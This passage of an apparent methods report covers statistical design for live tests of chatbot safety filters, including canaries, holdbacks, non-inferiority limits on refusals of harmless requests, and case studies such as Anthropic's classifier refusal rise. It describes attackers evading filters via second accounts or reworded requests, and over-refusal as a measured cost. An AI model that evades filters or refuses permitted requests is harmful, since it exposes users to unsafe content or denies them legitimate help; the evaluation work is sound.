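The next step is usually a canary deployment, which gives the candidate to a few real users. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting with 5% to 10% of traffic, watching delays, error rates and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and going back to the old version if these get worse. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for business software, in which the candidate serves 10% of traffic, the old version serves the rest, and the rollback is automatic.

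A canary is good at finding large, common faults. Suppose the chatbot in the running example has 200,000 conversations a day, each with one harmless request, and the developer applies the filter to 5% of them for two days, or 20,000 conversations in total. A bug that doubled refusals from 1% to 2% would produce 400 refusals instead of the expected 200, and someone would notice within hours. But at the baseline rate, the same 20,000 conversations would contain only about 10 unsafe replies. An effective filter would reduce them to about 6, and a useless one would do as well by luck about one time in eight. So a good canary result mainly shows that the filter didn't cause any obvious faults.

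The first users are often unusual as well. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that its limited preview was partly meant to find out whether legitimate users could still work reliably and efficiently behind the new safeguards. Only users the White House had approved had access then, and they were hardly typical. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company also moves its models from research to its own employees and then to the public, with a safety review before each step. Employees are a sensible first group for finding dangerous faults, but their refusal rates are a poor guide to those of students or nurses.

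Increasing a filter's share of traffic during a test can bias its comparison with the baseline. Suppose a filter with no effect gets 1% of a million conversations on Friday and 50% of a million on Saturday, and unsafe replies are twice as common on Saturday, at 80 per 100,000 instead of 40. Most of the filter's conversations take place on Saturday, so its combined rate is about 79 per 100,000. The baseline's conversations are spread over both days, so its rate is about 53. The filter therefore appears to raise the rate of unsafe replies by 48%. The developer can avoid this by comparing the two systems within each day, or by keeping the shares constant while collecting the data for the comparison.

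### What a randomised test assumes

Of the designs covered so far, only an A/B test can measure all three outcomes in the running example precisely enough to be useful, because real people receive the filter's refusals and either finish their tasks or don't. A canary becomes an A/B test if the developer picks its users at random, compares them with other users over the same days, and runs it until it reaches a planned size.

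Randomisation makes the arms alike at the start. The comparison also depends on what happens afterwards, and four assumptions matter most for safety changes.

Each user stays in one arm throughout the test. If every message is randomised separately, a person whom the filter refuses can try again. With even odds on each attempt, someone who asks four times has a 94% chance of reaching the baseline at least once. Harmless users would then finish tasks that the filter alone would have stopped, and the developer would conclude that the filter had not hindered them. Assigning by user prevents this, but the test then needs more messages, because messages from the same person tend to resemble one another. If many people share one company account, it is safer to assign the whole company to one arm.

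The comparison assumes that one user's arm doesn't affect another user's outcome. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials of social media can easily violate their own assumptions, especially when researchers want to know the effects on society at scale. If a few thousand people leave a platform while their friends stay, researchers learn little from the trial about what would happen if everyone left.

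Private conversations with a chatbot interfere with each other much less, but they can still do so. Someone in the baseline arm can pass an unsafe answer to a friend in the candidate arm. An agent that runs without the filter can send harmful instructions to another user's agent that has it. If the filter uses computing power that both arms share, it slows the baseline too, and the developer will underestimate the delay it adds. Randomising whole organisations or regions reduces the first two problems, but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

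Comparing two arms on live traffic assumes that attackers don't adapt or switch accounts. Unlike shoppers in a web page test, people who want instructions for a crime have a strong reason to seek out the unfiltered arm. In the running example, the filter reduces unsafe replies from 50 to 30 per 100,000 conversations. Suppose half of the people it blocks have a second account in the baseline arm and get their answer there. With 100,000 conversations in each arm, the baseline arm will have about 60 unsafe replies and the candidate arm will have 30. The test will show a 50% reduction, but the filter would achieve only 40% after a full launch, when there would be no unfiltered arm to switch to.

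The full launch also changes what attackers have to do. During the test, the easiest way around the filter is to open another account, so few people have a reason to look for a wording that beats it. Once every account has the filter, people do have a reason to look, and anyone who finds such a wording can post it online. A two-week test therefore measures how well the filter works against attackers who haven't yet needed to study it. The developer can partly correct for account switching by linking accounts that share a device or a payment card and reporting the result with and without them, but during the test it can't correct for the wordings attackers may find after launch.

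**The arms are the size the developer planned.** If the developer assigns users evenly and the arms end up different sizes, some users or conversations have gone missing, and they may not be typical. Suppose a useless filter makes some very long conversations crash before the chatbot can record them. The developer expects a million conversations in each arm but gets 990,000 in the candidate arm, a loss of 1%. If 150 of the 10,000 missing conversations contained an unsafe reply, the candidate arm will have 350 unsafe replies against 500 in the baseline arm. That looks like a reduction of about 29%, with a 90% interval that starts just above 20%, so the useless filter would pass the success criterion.

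Experimenters call this a sample ratio mismatch, and it is easy to detect. If the conversations were independent, chance would produce a gap of 10,000 between two arms of that size less than once in a billion tests. An even better check is to compare the number of users assigned to each arm with the number who appear in the data. When the arms don't match, the developer should find the cause before looking at any result, because no adjustment can recover unsafe replies that nobody recorded.

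### Measuring the effect after launch

A developer that launches the filter to everyone loses its comparison group, so it can see how many unsafe replies remain but not how many there would have been without the filter. Schultzberg describes the same problem for teams that launch changes on offline evidence alone. Live tests then cover only the doubtful cases, so the team can't see whether its offline results still predict what users experience. He recommends running an audit experiment on a random share of the changes that would otherwise launch without a live test.

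For a single filter, a holdback serves the same purpose. The developer keeps a small random group on the old system and continues the comparison. Suppose the chatbot now has 2 million conversations a week and the holdback gets 1% of them. After ten weeks, the holdback will have had 200,000 conversations and about 100 unsafe replies. If the filter still works as expected, the estimated reduction will be 40%, with a 90% interval from about 29% to 49%. That is precise enough to confirm that the filter still meets its criterion. An estimate from one week's data, with only about 10 unsafe replies in the holdback, would be very imprecise.

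A holdback can show whether the filter gradually becomes less effective as attackers adapt, which the original A/B test could not. But the developer has to keep the old system running and decide whether the held-back users get later safety fixes. If they don't, the comparison measures the combined effect of all the fixes. Attackers may also look for held-back accounts, which would make the filter appear better than it is. And some users keep receiving unsafe replies that the developer already knows how to prevent, which is hard to justify if the harm is severe.

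Without a holdback, the only comparison left is before and after launch, and modest effects in that comparison are hard to trust because Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour drifted within single deployments. For the median category of misbehaviour, that drift was larger than the change from one model to the next, though above the 75th percentile the change between models was larger. Even if system prompt updates caused some of the drift, before-and-after comparisons would have the same problem, since most launches take place among other updates.

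In the running example, suppose the rate of unsafe replies would have fallen from 50 to 38 per 100,000 without any filter, perhaps because a popular jailbreak stopped working. A useless filter launched that month would appear to have caused a 24% reduction. If the rate would instead have risen from 50 to 65, a filter that prevented 40% of unsafe replies would bring it to 39. The developer would then report a 22% reduction and think the filter was about half as effective as it was.

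A before-and-after comparison is sometimes the only option, as when a developer finds a dangerous flaw and has to fix it for everyone the same day. The developer can make the comparison more believable by including many weeks of data from before the launch, which show how much the failure rate usually moves, and by replaying the same old conversations with and without the fix. A fall much larger than any earlier movement is reasonable evidence that the fix worked, but a 20% fall in a rate that often moves by 20% is not.

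### When the baseline changes during the test

Randomisation protects a developer against drift that affects both arms, but the baseline itself can change during the test, as it did in an experiment on Meta's social networks. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (*Science*, 2023), Guess and colleagues gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first, while others kept the usual feed, in which an algorithm chooses and orders the posts. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the US presidential election. People with the chronological feed saw more untrustworthy content, and their political attitudes did not change significantly.

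Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes, which it called "break-glass" measures, to the usual Facebook feed around the election. Many were meant to push down misleading claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had pre-registered their plan, but Meta controlled the baseline, and platforms don't register changes to their algorithms.

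The original study found that the usual feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used separate data on news links to estimate that the share of views going to untrustworthy news on the usual feed fell by about 24% after the election. If that fall had applied to the whole experiment and only to the usual feed, the usual feed without the emergency changes would have contained about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, not 41%. This is an upper bound on the correction rather than an estimate, because the changes didn't cover the whole period and the two studies measured untrustworthy content differently. The 24% also comes from a before-and-after comparison, and Bagchi and colleagues accept that a surge of election misinformation may have affected it.

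Part of the baseline changed at least twice during the three-month experiment because Facebook altered its emergency measures. *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures* (Jackson, 2024) draws on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write, which describes 12 of the 63 measures. On 30 November, Facebook stopped demoting posts with keywords about voter fraud, and it resumed demoting them after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. It also withdrew some of its measures against hate speech and incitement in early December.

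Guess and colleagues stood by their findings, replying that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time and had warned in the paper that a different algorithm might give different results. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures, while the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, recalled that the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later critique, objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the measures.

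Both sides have a point. The random assignment worked, and the experiment gives a valid answer about Facebook's feed as it was in those months. It gives a much weaker answer about the ordinary feed, which most readers wanted to know about. Those readers had no way of knowing that the baseline was unusual.

An AI developer controls both arms, so it can avoid most of this. It can freeze the baseline for the length of the test, including the system prompt and the other filters, and log any change it has to make. If a change can't wait, for example because a new jailbreak spreads halfway through the test, the developer should make it in both arms at once, record the date, and report the candidate's effect separately for the periods before and after. In the running example, a fix that cut the baseline from 50 unsafe replies to 35 might prevent many of the same replies as the filter. If the filter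 then reduced the rate only from 35 to 30, a 14% reduction, it would fail the 20% criterion against the current baseline, even though it would have passed against the old one.

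## How large an improvement should count as success?

In the running example, the filter succeeds if the developer can show that it reduces unsafe replies by more than 20%. The plan also has to state what the 20% is a percentage of, because otherwise two honest teams could apply the criterion to the same traffic and disagree about whether the filter passed.

### Stating the quantity

Williams and colleagues reported the number of misbehaving replies per 100,000 model replies. They graded only the last reply in each sampled conversation and included only the Thinking versions of the GPT-5 models, which reason at length before they answer. They measured GPT-5.4 from 7 to 21 days after release, which excluded the first days, when people may use a new model in unusual ways. Their rates are therefore not comparable with a count of every reply or with figures for ChatGPT's faster models.

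For the running example, a complete statement might be "of all conversations that logged-in users start in the 14 days after they enter the test, the share with at least one reply that is unsafe under the registered grading rules". Fourteen days gives every user two full weekends. The plan should also specify whether staff, paid testers and automated accounts count.

The choice between counting unsafe replies per conversation and per reply can decide the result. Suppose a chatbot gives 50 unsafe replies in 100,000 conversations that average five replies each, a rate of 10 per 100,000 replies. A filter prevents none of them but makes the chatbot ask more clarifying questions, which adds two replies to the average conversation. The rate falls to 7.1 per 100,000 replies, an apparent reduction of 29%, although users receive as many unsafe replies as before.

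Counting per conversation avoids this, but the developer still has to decide how to count a user's second attempt after a refusal. Suppose the filter stops 30 of the 50 conversations that would have become unsafe, and 10 of the refused users then open a new conversation, reword the request and get the unsafe reply. The candidate arm has 30 unsafe conversations, the 20 that the filter missed plus the 10 second attempts, so the reduction is 40%. A developer that counted only each user's first conversation would find 20 and report a 60% reduction.

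So the count has to include everything a user does during the period. Refused conversations stay in the total, and one that contained an unsafe reply before the refusal still counts as unsafe. A filter can also change how many conversations people start, so the developer should check the result against unsafe conversations per user assigned to each arm, since the filter can't affect how many users are assigned.

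### Metrics that miss the harm

A precisely defined metric can still measure the wrong thing. In March 2023, TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily screen-time limit for users under 18. Teenagers who reached the limit saw a prompt they could dismiss by entering the passcode 1234, which the prompt supplied.

Massachusetts alleges in its lawsuit against TikTok that an internal presentation from January 2023 listed three success metrics for the tool, none of which was a reduction in the time teenagers spent on the app. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". Associated Press' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports, from a similar complaint by Kentucky that became public by accident, that average use fell from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day in an experiment. TikTok had allegedly planned to "revisit the design" if the tool reduced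 teenagers' use by more than 10%.

That last condition was a regression limit on the same outcome the tool was supposed to improve. Even a full 10% fall would have left the average at about 98 minutes, so no version within the limit could have brought the average teenager near an hour. The equivalent in the running example would be the developer promising to redesign its filter if unsafe replies fell by more than 10%. Massachusetts alleges that, for a separate dashboard that showed people their screen time, TikTok set a maximum fall of 5% in the time minors spent on the app.

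The experiment seems to have worked, since it measured the right outcome and found a fall of only 1.4%. If TikTok had registered a criterion such as a 15% fall in teenagers' daily use, this result would clearly have failed. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that TikTok employees knew too much time on social media can harm teenagers' mental health, so the company had a reason to set such a criterion.

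These are allegations by states that are suing TikTok, and the states chose which documents to quote. TikTok told the Associated Press that the Kentucky complaint took outdated documents out of context and that it had introduced its screen-time limits voluntarily. Scott Circuit Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2026) let Kentucky's case continue, but at that stage a court has to assume the alleged facts are true. NPR's *TikTok staff raised child safety alarms* (2026) reports that TikTok has settled several related cases before trial and that no jury has yet heard the evidence. TikTok could also argue that the prompt was meant to make teenagers aware of the time, but then it should have measured awareness, and "60-minute limit" was a misleading name.

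A second example in the Kentucky complaint is closer to the work of a chatbot filter. In internal messages, TikTok staff called the company's moderation figures "largely misleading" because they covered only the content it caught. According to the complaint, TikTok failed to remove about 36% of content that normalised paedophilia.

A developer that measures success by what its filter blocks will make the same mistake. Microsoft recommends tracking the percentage of prompts and responses that a content filter stops. This is useful for spotting faults, but the percentage also changes with the number of attackers, as the flag rate of Anthropic's filter does. The success criterion has to be based on the unsafe replies that reached users, so somebody has to grade replies that the filter let through.

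### Relative and absolute reductions

Williams and colleagues found that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, extremist replies rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 and hateful ones from 17.8 to 39.0. Extremist replies grew almost sixfold and hateful ones only about twofold, but there were about 21 more hateful replies per 100,000 and only about 4 more extremist ones.

A relative reduction is usually the better success criterion because the baseline rate can change during the test. If unsafe replies in the baseline arm fall from 50 to 35 per 100,000, a filter that stops 40% of them still shows a 40% reduction. An absolute target of 10 fewer per 100,000, set when the baseline rate was 50, would then require a 29% reduction instead of 20%.

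The absolute number matters more for deciding whether the filter is worth having, and developers can use it to choose the margin. At a baseline of 50 unsafe replies per 100,000 conversations, a 20% reduction prevents 10. The limit on refusals allows almost 100 extra refusals over the same conversations, if each contains one harmless request. A filter that only just met both thresholds would refuse about ten harmless requests for every unsafe reply it prevented. A developer that considers this too many should require a larger reduction or allow fewer refusals. At a baseline of 5, the same percentages would mean about 100 refusals for each unsafe reply prevented, so a developer should redo this calculation before applying a 20% criterion to another kind of harm.

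### Counting harms alike or weighting them

A single total counts an insult and a set of suicide instructions equally. The nine kinds of disallowed content in Williams and colleagues' data add up to nearly the same total for both models, about 233 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.1 and 225 for GPT-5.2. (Some replies may be counted under more than one kind.) But sexual content rose by two-thirds, while hate fell by more than half. Whether GPT-5.2 was safer depends on how bad one thinks each kind of content is.

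The developer could give each kind of harm a weight. Suppose that 45 of the 50 unsafe replies in the running example are insults and 5 are instructions for self-harm, and the developer decides that one set of instructions is as bad as 20 insults. The baseline then scores 145 points per 100,000 conversations. A filter that stops 20 insults and no instructions reduces unsafe replies by 40% but lowers the score by only 14%, to 125, so it fails.

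Using weights means that someone has to justify the weight of 20 before the data arrive. It also requires a much larger test, because a few heavily weighted events determine most of the score and their number varies a lot by chance. If a filter really cut both kinds of harm by 40%, showing that it reduced the weighted score by more than 20% would take about 1.9 million conversations per arm, compared with the 383,000 derived below for a simple count.

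I would not expect most developers to have that much traffic to spare, and a simpler plan will usually do.

The developer can limit each count to harms of roughly similar severity and set a separate threshold for severe harms. For the worst harms, that threshold will usually have to come from tests outside live traffic.

### Better than nothing, or better by enough

A developer can test whether the filter reduces unsafe replies at all, or whether it reduces them by more than a stated margin. The second is called a test of superiority by a margin. On a large service, the first criterion is too easy to meet. With about 15 million conversations per arm, a developer could statistically detect a drop from 50 to 48 unsafe replies per 100,000, but a 4% reduction would hardly justify the extra refusals.

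To test against the 20% margin, the developer compares the candidate's rate of unsafe replies with 0.8 times the baseline's rate. If *b* is the baseline's true rate, *c* is the candidate's, and *k* is 0.8, the quantity to estimate is *c* − *kb*. It is zero if the filter reduces unsafe replies by exactly 20%, and negative if the reduction is larger.

The required sample size follows in four steps:

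1. A conversation either contains an unsafe reply or doesn't, so the variance for one conversation is *b*(1 − *b*) in the baseline arm and *c*(1 − *c*) in the candidate arm. Multiplying the baseline rate by *k* multiplies its variance by *k*². With *n* conversations per arm, the variance of the estimate is [*c*(1 − *c*) + *k*²*b*(1 − *b*)] / *n*, and the standard error is its square root.
2. For a one-sided test at 5%, the filter passes if the estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors below zero.
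3. Estimates vary around the true value. For 80% of them to pass, the true value has to lie another 0.842 standard errors further down, or 2.487 in total.
4. Setting the distance between *kb* and *c* equal to 2.487 standard errors and solving for *n* gives the formula:

*n* = 2.487² × [*c*(1 − *c*) + *k*²*b*(1 − *b*)] / (*kb* − *c*)²

In the running example, *b* is 0.0005 and *c* is expected to be 0.0003. To show any reduction at all, *k* is 1, so *n* is about 6.18 × 0.0008 / 0.0002², or 124,000 conversations per arm. To show a reduction of more than 20%, *k* is 0.8. The numerator is then 0.0003 + 0.64 × 0.0005, or about 0.00062, and the denominator is 0.0001², so *n* is about 383,000 conversations per arm.

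The margin triples the size of the test because it halves the distance that the developer has to detect. The requirement rises quickly as the margin approaches the expected effect:

| Reduction the test must show (invented example, true reduction 40%) | Conversations per arm |
|---|---|
| More than 0% | 124,000 |
| More than 10% | 194,000 |
| More than 20% | 383,000 |
| More than 30% | 1,350,000 |

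The filter doesn't achieve a reduction of more than 40%, so no sample would be large enough to show one. If a developer sets the success criterion at the improvement it expects, the test will almost certainly fail.

With 383,000 conversations per arm, the filter passes only if the measured reduction is about 34% or more. It helps to state this figure in the plan alongside the 20%, because people who read only "20%" may be surprised when a filter with a measured reduction of 30% fails. Other approximations give slightly different sample sizes (one based on the logarithm of the ratio gives 398,000), so rounding up is sensible. The final test must be larger still, because the filter must also satisfy both regression constraints.

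The calculation also depends on guesses about the filter's effect and the baseline rate. If the filter's true reduction in unsafe replies is 30% instead of 40%, a test of this size will show that it beats the 20% margin only about one time in three. If the baseline rate is 25 per 100,000 instead of 50, the developer needs about twice as many conversations. Medical researchers often deal with the second problem by fixing the number of events instead of the number of patients. Here the developer would run the test until the two arms together had about 306 unsafe conversations, the number expected from the planned 766,000 conversations. Someone can monitor that combined total without learning which arm is ahead.

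### Rare harms

The number of unsafe replies determines how much a test can show, and the number of conversations matters only because it produces them. To detect a halving, a developer needs about 37 unsafe replies in the baseline arm and 19 in the candidate arm, whether they take a day to collect or a year. The table applies the formula, with *k* equal to 1, to the rates that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2:

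| Kind of unsafe reply | GPT-5.2 rate per 100,000 replies | Replies needed per arm to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 42,000 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 66,000 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 149,000 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 740,000 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 4,600,000 |

These figures are for showing any reduction at all. If the intervention halves self-harm replies, showing that the reduction is greater than 20% would take about 1.6 million replies per arm.

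Combining several rare harms into one measure gives more events, but the most common harm then makes up most of the total. In GPT-5.4's traffic, Williams and colleagues found 3.7 replies per 100,000 that gave unsafe assistance with self-harm and 32.1 that encouraged emotional reliance on the chatbot. A filter could cut the combined rate by a third without preventing any of the self-harm replies.

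Sometimes an arm contains no unsafe replies. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent replies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three. If 100,000 replies contain no unsafe advice about self-harm, the true rate could still be 3 per 100,000, not far below the 3.7 that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4. The rule also assumes that the grader catches every unsafe reply.

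Williams and colleagues used a more cautious version of the rule of three when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would reveal a new kind only if it appeared at least 10 times, and they allowed for up to 10 new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, they could then rule out new kinds that occurred more than about 2.9 times per 100,000. The rule of three would have given a limit of 0.4 per 100,000, but that limit is valid only if one example is enough to recognise an unfamiliar problem.

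### Several conversations from the same user

The formula assumes that conversations are independent, but one person trying to get instructions for a crime may produce ten unsafe conversations in an afternoon. If that person accounts for 10 of the 50 unsafe conversations in the baseline arm, the arm provides much less evidence than it would if all 50 came from different people.

The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of conversations per user and *ρ* measures how alike one user's conversations are. For a rare harm, *ρ* is roughly the chance that a conversation is unsafe given that another by the same user is. Suppose *ρ* is 0.05, which is 100 times the average rate in the running example. If every user has four conversations, the multiplier is 1.15 and the test needs about 440,000 conversations per arm instead of 383,000.

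Real users differ much more than that. If nine in ten have 2 conversations and one in ten has 22, the average is still 4, but heavy users contribute most of the conversations. *m* therefore has to be averaged over conversations instead of users, which gives 13. The multiplier becomes 1.6, and the test needs about 613,000 conversations per arm.

The developer can estimate both numbers from past traffic before it writes the plan. When it analyses the test, it can calculate the confidence interval by repeatedly resampling whole users instead of single conversations, which accounts for the similarity between conversations from the same user. It could also count users who received at least one unsafe reply, but that count would not change if a filter reduced one person's unsafe replies from ten to one.

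### Analysing only the conversations that the filter would affect

The filter leaves most conversations untouched, and those differ between the arms only by chance. Experimenters therefore often analyse only the "triggered" users, those the change would affect. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard method, which is to estimate the effect among triggered users and multiply it by the share of users who were triggered. If 5% of users are triggered, this reduces the variance of the estimate about 20-fold.

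Limiting the analysis to conversations where the filter would act helps less when the metric is a count of unsafe replies, because conversations without one add almost no noise. Suppose that in the running example the filter would act on 20 of the 50 unsafe conversations and miss 30. The 30 it misses occur in both arms and add only noise, so the developer can set them aside and compare 20 with 0. If the test finds five unsafe conversations that the filter would act on, the chance that all five land in the baseline arm by luck is 1 in 32, or about 3%. The developer needs about 34,000 conversations per arm to have an 80% chance of seeing at least five, instead of the 124,000 needed to compare all unsafe conversations.

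The 20% criterion applies to all unsafe replies, so the developer has to add back the ones that the filter misses. Let *t*₀ and *t*₁ be the rates of unsafe conversations among the triggered ones in the baseline and candidate arms, and *u* the rate among the rest. The filter meets the criterion if 0.8*t*₀ − *t*₁ − 0.2*u* is above zero. Since *u* is the same in both arms, the developer can estimate it from both together. The variance per conversation falls from about 62 to 13.4 (in units of one per 100,000), so the test needs roughly 83,000 conversations per arm instead of 383,000. With so few events, the developer should check that figure by simulation.

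The method works only if the developer knows which baseline conversations the filter would have acted on, so the developer must run the filter silently in the baseline arm. Deng and colleagues offer a substitute for cases where the developer can see who was triggered only in the treated arm. The method also assumes, as *Network experimentation at scale (2020)* states formally, that being triggered doesn't depend on the arm. Refusals quickly break this assumption, because people who have been refused change their wording and may set off the filter again or avoid it.

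The developer can solve this by including each user in the analysis from their first trigger and counting everything they do afterwards. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes a similar rule that counts all of a triggered user's activity in the analysis period, even on days without a trigger. This brings back some of the noise, but it also captures second attempts, which a shadow deployment would miss. The two arms should contain about the same number of triggered users, and Deng and colleagues warn that complicated triggers often fail this check. The method helps little with a retrained model, since almost every reply may change.

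### Harms that need a separate test

None of these methods helps with a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. By the rule of three, a developer would need 30 million conversations without a failure to show that the rate is below one in ten million, which would take 150 days at 200,000 conversations a day. Detecting a halving of the rate would require about 370 million conversations per arm.

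Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could include more of the conversations likely to go wrong and then correct for the bias. This would help with known risks, but they note that it wouldn't be enough if a new feature caused failures that old conversations don't trigger.

Live traffic is also a poor test of resistance to determined attackers. If nobody with the necessary skill attacks during the test, both arms will record no successful attacks, however easily an expert could have beaten the filter. The plan therefore needs a second threshold from adversarial testing, in which the developer pays skilled people to try to defeat the system. In the running example, the plan might require that attackers succeed in no more than 12 of 1,000 attempts against the candidate. If the attempts were independent, that would show a success rate below 2% for attackers of that skill using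 those methods. One person's attempts, like one user's conversations, are not independent, so the plan should spread the attempts over many testers. It should also state what happens if a tester finds a single method that works on almost every request, because that is more dangerous than 12 unrelated successes.

A filter meant to reduce everyday harm as well as resist attack should have to meet both the live criterion and the adversarial one before launch. For a filter aimed only at catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, ordinary traffic may contain no relevant events. The developer should therefore make the adversarial threshold the success criterion and use the live test only to measure how much the filter worsens the service for ordinary users.

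## How much regression may be tolerated?

The running example allows refusals of harmless requests to rise by less than 0.1 percentage points and task completion to fall by less than 0.5 points. The developer needs a reason for each number and a test large enough to show that the filter stays within both limits.

### The non-inferiority test

Call the true rise in the refusal rate *d* and the largest acceptable rise, the margin, *M*. The null hypothesis, which the data have to rule out, is that *d* is at least *M*. The test has three steps:

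1. Subtract the baseline arm's refusal rate from the candidate arm's to estimate *d*.
2. Add 1.645 standard errors to the estimate. This gives the upper end of the 90% confidence interval.
3. Pass the filter only if that upper limit is below *M*.

Suppose each arm has 200,000 harmless requests, and the refusal rate is 1.00% under the baseline and 1.03% under the candidate. The estimated rise is 0.03 points and its upper confidence limit is 0.08, below the permitted 0.1, so the filter passes. If the candidate's rate were 1.05%, the upper limit would be 0.102 and the filter would fail, even though the estimated rise is half the permitted one. The developer applies the same test to the fall in the task completion rate.

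Drug regulators are stricter. The European Medicines Agency expects the entire 95% confidence interval to lie on the acceptable side of the margin, which allows a false pass 2.5% of the time instead of 5%.

A much weaker rule is to pass the filter if the test finds no significant worsening. The table compares the two rules for a hypothetical filter that raises refusals from 1.0% to 1.3%, an increase three times the permitted one. The last column gives the chance that a filter with no effect on refusals passes the non-inferiority test.

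| Harmless requests per arm | Bad filter passes "no significant worsening" | Bad filter passes non-inferiority test | Harmless filter passes non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85% | 2% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 37% | under 1% | 18% |
| 100,000 | under 1% | under 1% | 73% |

Under the weak rule, a developer that would rather not find a problem can run a small test. The non-inferiority rule gives developers a reason to collect enough data, because even a good filter will usually fail a small test.

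Medical researchers often used to claim that two treatments were equivalent because an ordinary test had found no significant difference between them. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports, published between 1992 and 1996, of studies that investigated whether two treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. Researchers made this mistake in 59 of the reports, and only 23% of the reports used a suitable test with a margin fixed beforehand.

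Careless execution makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. If some people in the candidate arm don't have the filter, the arms become more alike, so the filter is less likely to meet the success criterion but more likely to satisfy the constraints. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that when 10% of patients cross over to the other arm, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. In a chatbot test, a configuration fault that left a quarter of the candidate arm unfiltered would make a rise of 0.12 points look like 0.09.

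An insensitive metric has the same effect. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* lists insensitive metrics and samples that are too small among the reasons why failing to find a difference proves little. If a grader marks nearly every task as completed, the completion rate won't fall however bad the answers get. The developer can check for this before the test by grading replies from a deliberately weakened model and confirming that the score drops.

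### Was Anthropic's 2025 rise in refusals significant?

Anthropic's web summary of *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the first filter's 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals as slight and not statistically significant. The rise amounts to 19 of the 5,000 Claude.ai conversations sampled.

Whether a gap of 19 is large depends on how Anthropic made the comparison. If it had sampled separate sets of 5,000 conversations for the unguarded and guarded models, chance differences between the sets could easily produce a gap of that size. Assuming a baseline refusal rate of 1%, as in the running example, the 95% interval for the change in refusal rate would run from a fall of 0.04 percentage points to a rise of 0.80, and the result would indeed not be significant.

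But *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a single sample of 5,000 conversations on which Anthropic evaluated its approach. For the chemistry questions in an appendix, the researchers sampled the model's replies, counted its refusals, and then ran the classifiers on the same inputs and outputs to see how many more they blocked. If they did the same with the 5,000 conversations, the 19 extra refusals are all cases in which the model answered and the classifiers blocked the exchange. Classifiers that only block can't turn a refusal into an answer, so they can only add refusals. In that case, refusals certainly rose, and the only open question is how large the rise would be across all Claude.ai traffic.

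The matched calculation treats the 19 extra refusals as a count of events in 5,000 trials. This gives a 90% interval of about 0.25 to 0.56 points. The lower end is well above the running example's limit of 0.1, so a developer with that limit would have shown a breach. If the true rise were 0.1 points, we would expect 5 extra refusals, and chance would produce 19 or more in fewer than one in 100,000 samples. Readers could not see this from the published error bars because Anthropic calculated them separately for each system's refusal rate, which ignores the matching.

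This result depends on the assumption that Anthropic did not generate new replies for the guarded system. If it did, the model might have refused some requests in one run and answered them in the other, and 19 would be the net difference. But for the rise to be non-significant, at least 38 conversations would have to have switched from refused to answered, and with a 1% baseline the unguarded model would have refused only 50. A few of the 19 may have been real requests for weapons information, which the filter was right to block, though such requests must be very rare in a random sample of ordinary traffic.

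Anthropic did set limits on refusals beforehand. When tuning the filter, the researchers required it to add no more than 0.5 points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat. If that limit had applied to the live sample, the filter would have narrowly missed it, since the upper end of the matched interval is 0.56. The rise may have been acceptable for a filter against chemical weapons. A fair report would have been "0.38 points, and probably no more than 0.56", whereas "not statistically significant" suggests that the rise might have been zero.

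The sample was also too small for a tighter limit. With 5,000 matched conversations, a filter would meet a 0.1-point limit only if it added at most one refusal.

### Combining several constraints

A launch decision usually depends on several tests at once. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rule that the music service Spotify uses. It launches a change only if:

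- at least one success metric has significantly improved
- every guardrail metric has passed a non-inferiority test
- no metric has significantly worsened
- no check on the experiment itself, such as the one for arms of unequal size, has failed.

In one example, a Spotify feature is supposed to increase the minutes of music people play. Podcast minutes are the guardrail, and Spotify also watches for an increase in crashes.

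Each constraint can be tested at the full 5% false-pass rate, because the filter must pass all of them to launch. Suppose the filter truly raises refusals by 0.1 points. It can launch only if it wrongly passes the refusal test, which happens at most 5% of the time, and having to pass the completion test as well can't make that more likely. Researchers who run many tests normally make each one stricter, but that correction is meant for rules under which any one success is enough, where every extra test adds another chance of a false success. Spotify divides the 5% only among its success metrics, because any one of those is enough. If the developer in the running example divided it among all three tests, it would need about a third more conversations to meet a stricter standard than it had set.

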